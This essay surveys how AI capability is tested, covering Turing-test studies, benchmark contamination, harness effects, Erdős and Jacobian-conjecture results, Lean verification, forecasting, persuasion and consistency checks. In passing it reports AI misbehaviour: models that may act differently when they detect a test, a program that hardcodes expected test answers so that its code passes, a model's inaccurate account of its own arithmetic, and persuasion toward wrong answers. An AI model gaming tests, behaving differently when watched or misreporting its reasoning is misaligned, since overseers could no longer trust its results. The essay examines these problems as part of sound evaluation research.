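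Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge used a split screen to talk to a person and a program for five minutes. The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In some games the model was told little more than to convince the judge that it was human. In others it also had a persona prompt to write like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The peer-reviewed version, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute experiment with 205 more people. The last column below gives the results of that experiment, as reported in Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The figures show how often judges picked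 the program as the human.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if judges do no better than chance at finding the human, so the pass mark is about 50 per cent. Across the two groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73 per cent of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it only half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and taken it as a sign of being human.

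The judges' questions help explain the mistake. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or "more 'humanly' language". Some of the most accurate judgements came from noticing that a witness didn't know something. Judges also did well when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may simply have been better judges.

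To pass the Turing test, a model has to hide much of what it can do. Turing expected this and suggested that the machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness." That makes it a poor test of superhuman ability, since a model that multiplied two nine-digit numbers in a second would fail.

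### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass any test based on typed conversation without being intelligent at all. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and storing the list in a machine. Whenever the judge typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began exactly as the current one had and type the next line. Its replies would be as good as the programmers could make them. Block thought all the intelligence on display would belong to the programmers, because the machine would only be matching strings of letters.

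Nobody could build this machine. If a judge types 100 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible sequences is

$$(10^5)^{100}=10^{500}$$

and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, and a table with one entry for every atom would cover one in 10²⁰ of them. A judge can get through 100 words quickly. In the 15-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, the median conversation had 22 messages, about half of them from the judge, so messages of nine or ten words would be enough.

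The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this to reply to Block in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Block had shown that passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But if a test is long enough and the judge's messages are hard to predict, no table that fits in the universe could pass except by extraordinary luck. A machine that passes must produce its replies from something vastly smaller than a full table of replies, so it must have some general way of handling messages that nobody prepared it for. Small talk is weaker evidence because a modest stock of replies covers much of it.

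The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects this reply in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He accepts that the table is too big to build but considers this irrelevant. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large it has to be is an open question, and that we now know from language models that it can be quite small. He is right that Shieber's argument excludes only tables. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

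Block's machine is a weaker objection to claims about what a machine can do. It really could converse for up to an hour, much as a stored table of sums can add the numbers it covers. After that it would fail, because it would have nothing left to look up. An examiner who cares about results therefore needs to know whether the machine will keep succeeding beyond the cases tested.

### What a high score leaves open

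Examiners usually describe this problem in terms of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, warns that a machine can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without being better than them at that ability. The Winograd schemas, for example, turned out to test how well a program interprets pronouns. Burden adds that a test can be valid for some test-takers and not others. A written intelligence test that works well for people would give a dog zero, because dogs can't read. A bar exam relies on the fact that people who pass it can usually also follow a client's story and notice inconsistencies in it, but a machine that passes may not be able to do either.

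The classic case of a misleading success is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reliable only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Without realising it, questioners moved their heads when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he stopped when he saw the movement. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar effect in an image classifier. Many of the horse photographs in its training collection had the same source tag in a corner, and the classifier had learned to use the tag to identify horses. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

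Hans succeeded by picking up a cue from outside the problem. With contamination, the cue is the answer itself, which the model has already seen in training. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 shows how hard it can then be to interpret a score. It examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people had checked. A model has to change a program's code to fix a reported fault, and gets credit if the program then passes a set of tests. Leading models were scoring near 80 per cent.

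OpenAI examined 138 coding benchmark problems that a strong model often failed. According to Landgrebe and Smith, 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and some tests rejected working code. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

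Faulty tests make models look worse than they are and contamination makes them look better, but a faulty test can also reward contamination. Suppose a test accepts only a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentions. A good programmer will usually fail, while a model that has memorised the official solution will pass. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If they all worked like this, an excellent programmer who had never seen the solutions would score about 84 per cent, and a much higher score would be a sign of memory more than skill. The audit covered only problems that models tended to fail, so it doesn't show that most of the benchmark was faulty.

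We can't measure how large the effect was by replacing the benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. The newer test includes code that was never public, but its tasks are also longer and harder, so we can't tell from the total scores how much each difference contributed to the gap.

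Sometimes the evidence of contamination is clearer. Deng and colleagues (2024) hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. There are many possible wrong answers, so a model that supplies the missing one has very probably seen the question. But a review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all conditions.

Developers can also raise a score without improving the model, by choosing which results to report. Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and published only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each one's measured rating is typically off by 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average.

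Changing a familiar rule can expose memorisation. Ananya describes an experiment that asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. The answer is 89 in base 10. In base 9, 7 and 2 make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, which gives 100. GPT-4 did better than chance on such sums but far worse than on ordinary ones, which suggests that its skill depended partly on familiar examples. But people are also slower and less accurate in base 9, so an examiner would need to know how much worse they get before concluding that the model lacked an ability people have.

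### What a low score leaves open

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker may stumble over a sentence when tired. A person who forgot their glasses may fail a reading test, but that is only weak evidence that they can't read.

Researchers on animal minds have often taken failure on a test as proof that an ability is absent. For decades gibbons seemed unable to solve the simple problem of pulling a string to get food. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck noticed that their long, hooked hands, which suit them to swinging through trees, can't easily pick up a string from a flat surface. When he raised the strings, the gibbons solved the problem. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, draw on the work of the primatologist Frans de Waal to warn that an AI's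 failure on a test doesn't prove it lacks the ability either.

A language model also needs a suitable test setup to show what it can do. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive worlds whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows a model what is happening and carries out the actions it chooses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information available to the model during a long task.

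The higher score shows that Astra could solve nearly all of the benchmark with different support, though someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that it couldn't solve more than a third. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The lower score is better for ranking Astra against other models, because they all get the same harness, while the higher one is a better guide to what a customer with OpenAI's software can expect. The harness helps the model much as a notebook helps a person with a poor memory, so there is good reason to describe the harness when reporting the result.

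The instructions can matter as much as the software. GPT-4.5 fooled about twice as many judges with the persona prompt as without it, so its results with the basic instructions greatly understated how well it could imitate a person. Those results did reveal a weakness, though. Without the persona prompt, the models had to work out for themselves how to appear human, and Bergen observed that they were better at appearing human than at working out how to.

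Low scores can also come from the mix of questions. Burden uses mazes to illustrate the difference between measuring performance on a particular test and measuring a capability. Suppose a program solves every maze up to ten squares wide and none that are wider. It scores 80 per cent on a test in which 80 per cent of the mazes are that small, and 20 per cent on a test in which 20 per cent are. Reporting the widest maze it can reliably solve gives the same result for both tests, and also predicts how it will do on a new set. This also helps explain failures. If the program solves small mazes, its failure on larger ones can't be due to how the examiner presented them, unless size itself makes the presentation harder to follow. But few abilities have a measure of difficulty as obvious as width.

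A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

Examiners can rarely try every harness and every prompt, so a failure is usually weaker evidence than a well-controlled success. A failure is stronger evidence when people who want the system to succeed have tried hard to get it to do the task and can't. Even then, it is evidence only about that system. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent, but within six months it was clear that this score didn't show a limit on machines in general.

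### Whether behaviour is enough

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that machines with general intelligence already exist. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they point out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. They say that no single test is conclusive but the evidence accumulates, and they see no reason to demand more of a machine. They add that we credit people with general intelligence on far weaker evidence than we have from language models.

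Maudlin answers that we do have other evidence about people, because we know they have human brains. A shopper can tell at a glance that a supermarket apple is real, but would be foolish to rely on a glance after learning that skilled craftsmen had filled the shop with imitations. He argues that what we know about how engineers built a language model should likewise affect what we conclude from its answers.

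This is a sound point about evidence. We can judge a stranger's intelligence from a short conversation because we know from experience which other abilities go with talking sensibly in people. With a model, we have to check those abilities one by one. But the comparison with apples also supports Chen and his colleagues in one respect, because biting a wax apple exposes it, and a bite is another test of behaviour. Maudlin would presumably reply that a perfect imitation could pass every test without having grown on a tree. That matters for apples, because whether something is an apple depends partly on where it came from. Whether intelligence also depends on a system's origin or inner workings is a question about what the word means, and someone who only wants to know whether the machine can do the job does not need to answer it.

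Landgrebe and Smith object to the evidence itself, extending their argument about past data to fixed benchmarks. They accept that a faulty benchmark doesn't show that an ability is absent. Their objection also applies less to the evidence Chen and his colleagues have in mind, which includes open-ended conversation and new problems as well as benchmark scores.

The researchers Cherep, Singh and Maes think the usual tests record too little behaviour, because most record whether a system succeeded but not how. They imagine two programs that each repair some faulty code so that it passes all its tests. One writes in the expected answers for those tests, while the other finds and fixes the underlying fault. Both get the same score, so an employer can't use it to decide which program to trust. In general, a score can't identify a property if two systems can get the same score but differ in that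 property.

Their remedy is to record the steps a system takes and deliberately change its surroundings. In one of the studies they cite, Raffin and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of making a simulated robot walk. One used a network trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusted the robot's movements according to its sensors. The other repeated a simple rhythm and ignored the sensors. Both did well on standard tests of walking. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained network did much worse, while the simple rhythm worked as well as before. Someone who saw only the standard scores might have expected the more sophisticated method to cope better.

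Tests of this kind let us infer more about mechanism from behaviour. Chen and his colleagues could accept them because the tests rely only on behaviour, and anyone worried about memorised answers could accept them too. They wouldn't satisfy Maudlin, who would still want to know what was going on inside the system.

### Looking inside a model that adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the computations inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. They first trained a second network to stand in for parts of the model. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret than the model's own because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then traced which features affected which others on the way to the answer.

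The researchers found that the model runs two processes side by side. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. The model then combines the results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Nothing in the process they had traced matched this account. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever method gave the right numbers. A Turing test judge who asked for an explanation would have received a convincing but inaccurate one. People's reports of their own thinking can also be wrong, but the real process is much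 harder to trace in a person.

The study can also help settle whether the model has a general ability or only a store of answers. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a model that had memorised every sum would need an entry for each. This model uses the same feature for 6 and 9 in every pair with those last digits, such as 36 and 59 or 16 and 89. A hundred such combinations cover all the pairs. So the model does look something up, like Block's machine or a child who knows by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, but it uses a small table as part of a general procedure.

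The same feature was active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. The model used its addition procedure to work out the year, which is good evidence that the ability extends beyond the form in which people usually test it. An examiner who gave the model only written sums would never have discovered this.

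Knowing the procedure also helps predict mistakes. If the rough estimate goes wrong but the last digit is right, the answer should be out by a multiple of ten, whereas guessing should not make such errors especially common. An examiner could check this on new sums without looking inside the model again.

But researchers can rarely get evidence this clear. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Anthropic reported at the time that understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. A method that slow can't yet explain how a model helps to find a proof 17 million lines long.

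## Tests of superhuman ability whose answers can be checked

Examiners can test a model more capable than they are by asking for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, they can check a proof without knowing how the model found it or being able to find it themselves.

The number 8,051, for example, is the product of two primes. To find them, you could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until you reached 83, the 23rd prime. To check the answer, 83 × 97, you need only one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding the factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, but any laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second.

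How hard a problem is depends on the method. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A candidate that gives a correct answer may therefore have used a clever method, done a lot of computation or copied the answer.

### Contests and ratings

In a game like chess, the rules decide who wins, and the Elo system turns the results into ratings. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the system predicts that A's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win, will be

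$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings should each score 50 per cent. A player with a 200-point lead should score 76 per cent, and one with a 400-point lead should score 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent. After each game, the organisers change a player's rating by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 20, a player with a 400-point lead gains 1.8 points for a win and loses 18.2 for a defeat.

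The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of its predictions. Ratings therefore compare players with each other, not with perfect play. Two people who never make a mistake at noughts and crosses will draw every game and have equal ratings, but two equally bad beginners will also have equal ratings. In chess, computers have worked out the result of best play from every position with seven or fewer pieces, though not for the whole game, so an examiner can count a program's mistakes in those positions.

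Very large rating gaps are also hard to check directly. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 2,130 points higher with search than without, which implies that the weaker version would score about one point in 211,000 games. A single rating can't describe players who beat one another in a circle. The programs trained to trick KataGo beat it nearly every time, but they lose to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

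Even so, contests have an advantage over exams, because an exam has a maximum mark. Manheim notes that people and machines both get perfect scores on some of the hardest tests, so those tests can't show which is better. Contests between chess programs had no such limit, so people could use them to tell that programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to pull far ahead of the best grandmasters.

### A counterexample that a reader can check

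One test in mathematics is to give a model an open problem, which nobody has solved. The model can't have memorised the answer, provided that the problem really is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

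The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was certainly open. It concerns maps made of polynomials, which are formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. In three dimensions, such a map turns three numbers into three new ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. A single map with a constant, non-zero determinant that sends two different points to the same place would refute this, because no map could send that place back to both.

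In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced such a map, found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into

$$a=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$b=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$c=2x-3x^2y-x^3z$$

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), everything disappears except the *z* in the first line, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. Then

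$$a=-\tfrac18\times\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac94\times\tfrac14=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$$

$$b=-\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0$$

$$c=2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$$

The two points land in the same place, and so does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). It takes longer to check by hand that the determinant is −2 everywhere, but a computer algebra program can do it almost at once. Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that a determinant of this kind could have 1,299 coefficients that all need to cancel, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed.

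*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the result using the proof checker Isabelle. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs further counterexamples in every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Generations of mathematicians had failed to find the counterexample, and anyone who can multiply fractions can check most of it. It is less clear as a test of a machine, because people chose the problem and worked with the model. We also don't know how many other problems people tried with the same model and abandoned.

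### FrontierMath Erdős

In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained more generally that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to avoid these problems. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. Bloom chose the benchmark's 68 Erdős problems from those still open in August 2026, selecting the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, where a solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal.

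Earlier benchmarks of open problems required an object that a program could check, such as a graph or a polynomial. But most open problems require a proof that something is always true, and a search for an object can't succeed if the object doesn't exist. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore ask for a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Each model works alone, without internet access, and gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

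Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results for five models and some extra attempts outside the rules. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks how many problems anyone has solved.

| Who tried | Conditions | Solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Official run | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 | Official run | 0 each |
| GPT-6 Astra, including extra attempts | Larger budgets and repeated attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 |
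| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | No limits | 17 |

The official score depends heavily on the budget. Astra disproved one problem on all six of its attempts, once for $47. It disproved another on two of four attempts, but the cheaper of those cost $405, too much to count toward the score. More money didn't always help, since Astra made 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems without solving any. Many of the later solutions came from a large release of proofs in October by OpenAI, which hadn't worked within Epoch's limits.

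A low score may also reflect the work of writing the proof in Lean, since a model could find the right argument but run out of money before it finished the Lean version. When an OpenAI model disproved another famous Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

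Nobody has given mathematicians the same 68 problems under the same limits, so the benchmark lacks the usual human baseline. It instead compares a model with everyone who had already worked on each problem. That comparison is very demanding for a famous problem, but it may not be for an obscure one, which perhaps nobody had tried very hard to solve. Bloom selected against obscure problems for this reason, though he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to a known method.

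### What a Lean proof guarantees

A Lean proof guarantees that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, as long as the checking software works. The software has to catch cheating as well as mistakes, because a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial or add the conclusion as an axiom. Epoch uses a checker that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and then rechecks the whole proof from scratch.

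Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone forgot to write "positive", Lean would accept a disproof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Real cases are more subtle. One of Erdős's problems uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

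The organisations that certified the Riemann hypothesis proof checked that it proved the right statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that the statement was in Lean's mathematical library before the proof existed, and experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on his university's computers and found no errors. He is also writing a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

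Checking a Lean proof doesn't check the paper published with it either. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, as both a paper and Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

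On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written math manuscripts, the largest collection of its kind. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published, in 372 groups, the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it has revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch, cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

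By late November only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, without which nobody can tell what kinds of problem it cannot solve.

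The results without Lean proofs need human readers, and few are available. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Such a proof remains unchecked until someone formalises it or works through it. The 42 per cent are much stronger evidence. If even a few dozen of them settle questions that specialists had worked on seriously, that would be an output no individual mathematician has matched in such a short time.

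### Forecasting

Outside mathematics, the world can sometimes mark the answer. Forecasters give probabilities for future events, and an examiner waits to see what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

$$(p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives rain an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

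Luck makes short tests unreliable. Suppose each of a series of unrelated events has a 70 per cent chance of happening. Anna always says 70 per cent and Ben always says 60. In the long run Anna averages 0.21 and Ben a slightly worse 0.22. But over ten events Ben gets the better score 35 per cent of the time, because he does better whenever six or fewer of them happen. Anna's expected lead would reach twice the typical size of the random variation only after roughly 340 events. As with Elo ratings, the scores also don't show how close anyone is to the best possible. Anna's 0.21 is the best possible long-run average for these events, but we can only tell because we know the true probabilities, which nobody does in practice.

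The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, puts the same questions to people and models. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. These figures are more than a year old.

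Forecasts can't be scored until the events happen. A question about the next election may take four years to settle, and by then the model is obsolete. Examiners who use short-term questions instead are assuming that the same skill applies to long-term ones. They can't safely use past events, because the model may have read what happened.

A better system can also look worse when the correct answer becomes clear only later. Manheim imagines a model that detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. If the test uses doctors' readings as the correct answers, it scores the model as wrong. A year later, doctors may be able to diagnose the cancer, but someone would have to compare that diagnosis with the model's original answer, and Manheim doubts that anyone will.

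Rare outcomes take a lot of data to measure. Manheim counts driverless cars as already superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers, but showing that they also cause fewer deaths takes far more driving. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe would have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 300 million miles without one. So a company would need about that many miles with no deaths to be reasonably sure that its cars were safer. The result would also apply only to the conditions of the test. Manheim points out that the cars obey speed limits, so nobody knows whether they could drive much faster than people and still be safer.

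### Persuasion

Researchers can test persuasion more quickly by randomly assigning people to talk to a person or a model and then measuring what they believe or do. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people took part in short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those details, it had no reliable advantage.

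The human debaters in that study were ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used a much harder comparison in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June preprint. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence than questionnaire answers, because people may give an answer to be polite but are less likely to donate for that reason.

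A ratio like this can make the difference in behaviour sound larger than it is. Suppose people give £1 on average without any appeal, £1.20 after talking to a canvasser and £1.60 after talking to a machine. The machine has three times the canvasser's effect but raises only a third more money. The test conditions also matter, because a canvasser who is persuasive in person may be much less so when she has to type.

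With those limits, persuasion is one of the clearest cases of a superhuman social ability, because the comparison group is expert and the outcome doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But success at persuasion doesn't show that the persuader is right. In another 2025 study, Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to steer quiz-takers towards correct or incorrect answers, and a language model did better than the paid persuaders at both.

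### An exam that the machine sets

All these tests use questions that people chose. In February 2026 the essay *Measuring ASI* proposed that a machine could prove itself an artificial superintelligence, or ASI, by setting an exam for people. Even experts with search engines and other AI models must be unable to answer the questions. The answers must be easy to verify once revealed, and the machine must have the answer key.

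The essay tested this on two models of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a 20-word sentence and asked people to reconstruct it from its initial letters, its Scrabble score and the sum of its characters' numerical values. The sum is correct only if the opening capital is counted as lowercase. Even with a correct sum, many other sentences could fit the clues, and the only reason to prefer Gemini's is that Gemini wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that it said followed a hidden rule, but the first word did not fit the rule Claude later stated.

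A machine doesn't need intelligence to pass the original version of the test. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and recovering the text from the code is practically impossible. A few lines of software could choose a long random number, publish its code and ask us for the number. Nobody could find the number, but anyone could check it, and the program would already have it. A comment on *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, which discusses the proposal, raises this objection. By then, *Measuring ASI* had added a fourth requirement, which the hash program can't meet: the machine must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key.

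The stricter version is still a weaker test than it is meant to be. One reader of *Measuring ASI* suggested factoring a number more than 600 digits long. A large enough quantum computer could do that with a method known since 1994, but nobody would conclude that it was more intelligent than people in general. A machine that chooses its own questions can also pick only those it can answer, which hides its failures. Tao made the same complaint about company announcements. Finally, nobody can prove that people are unable to answer a new question. The most convincing evidence is that many experts have tried for years and failed, but that evidence exists only for questions people already ask.

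*What AI scores* points out that the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture comes close to meeting the requirements. But the disproof would have been just as impressive if nobody had called it an exam. The proposal seems most useful for letting machines contribute questions that people haven't thought of, alongside a fixed list like Bloom's.

### Where checking stops

Manheim expects that people will probably notice when machines become superhuman at mathematics, because a machine will rigorously prove things that people can't. But success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. A model trained on problems with checkable answers has learned what those checks reward, and neither a proof nor a chess rating shows how well it would treat a patient.

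The model's ability might still carry over, but Manheim worries that we wouldn't know. Suppose it recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong for a patient but that would work better than anything they would prescribe. A doctor who compared the recommendation with standard practice would mark it as a mistake. She would also be unlikely to give the patient the drug, and unless the patient took it, no outcome could show that the model was right.

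## Tests for answers that no person can check

A doctor who can't tell whether a model's unusual prescription is right may still be able to detect a mistake. She could describe the same patient twice in different words. If the model recommends a drug the first time and calls it dangerous the second, at least one answer is wrong. She could also ask another model to look for a specific error, such as a clash with a medicine the patient already takes, and then check only that point herself. Researchers have built tests from both ideas. In a third kind of test, they start from a known answer and work backwards to a question that is hard to solve, so they can tell whether the model's answer is right.

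### Looking for contradictions

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening and a 50 per cent chance of not happening. The two should add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong. If the true chance of the event is 55 per cent, each forecast is off by 5 points. If it is anything else, at least one is off by more. An examiner can therefore tell that the forecaster has made an error of at least 5 points without knowing anything about the event.

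Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The examiner needs a rule of the form

$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\implies Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer to question *x*. *P* is a relation between the questions, such as one being the negation of the other, and *Q* is a relation that the correct answers must then have, such as adding up to 1. Any set of answers that breaks the rule contains at least one error, though the rule doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

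The researchers applied this to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and people often can't say whether a rating is right. But some pairs of positions must have equal ratings. If there are no pawns on the board and neither side can castle, turning the board by 90 degrees makes no difference to the game. The rating should also stay about the same after Leela plays the move it rates best.

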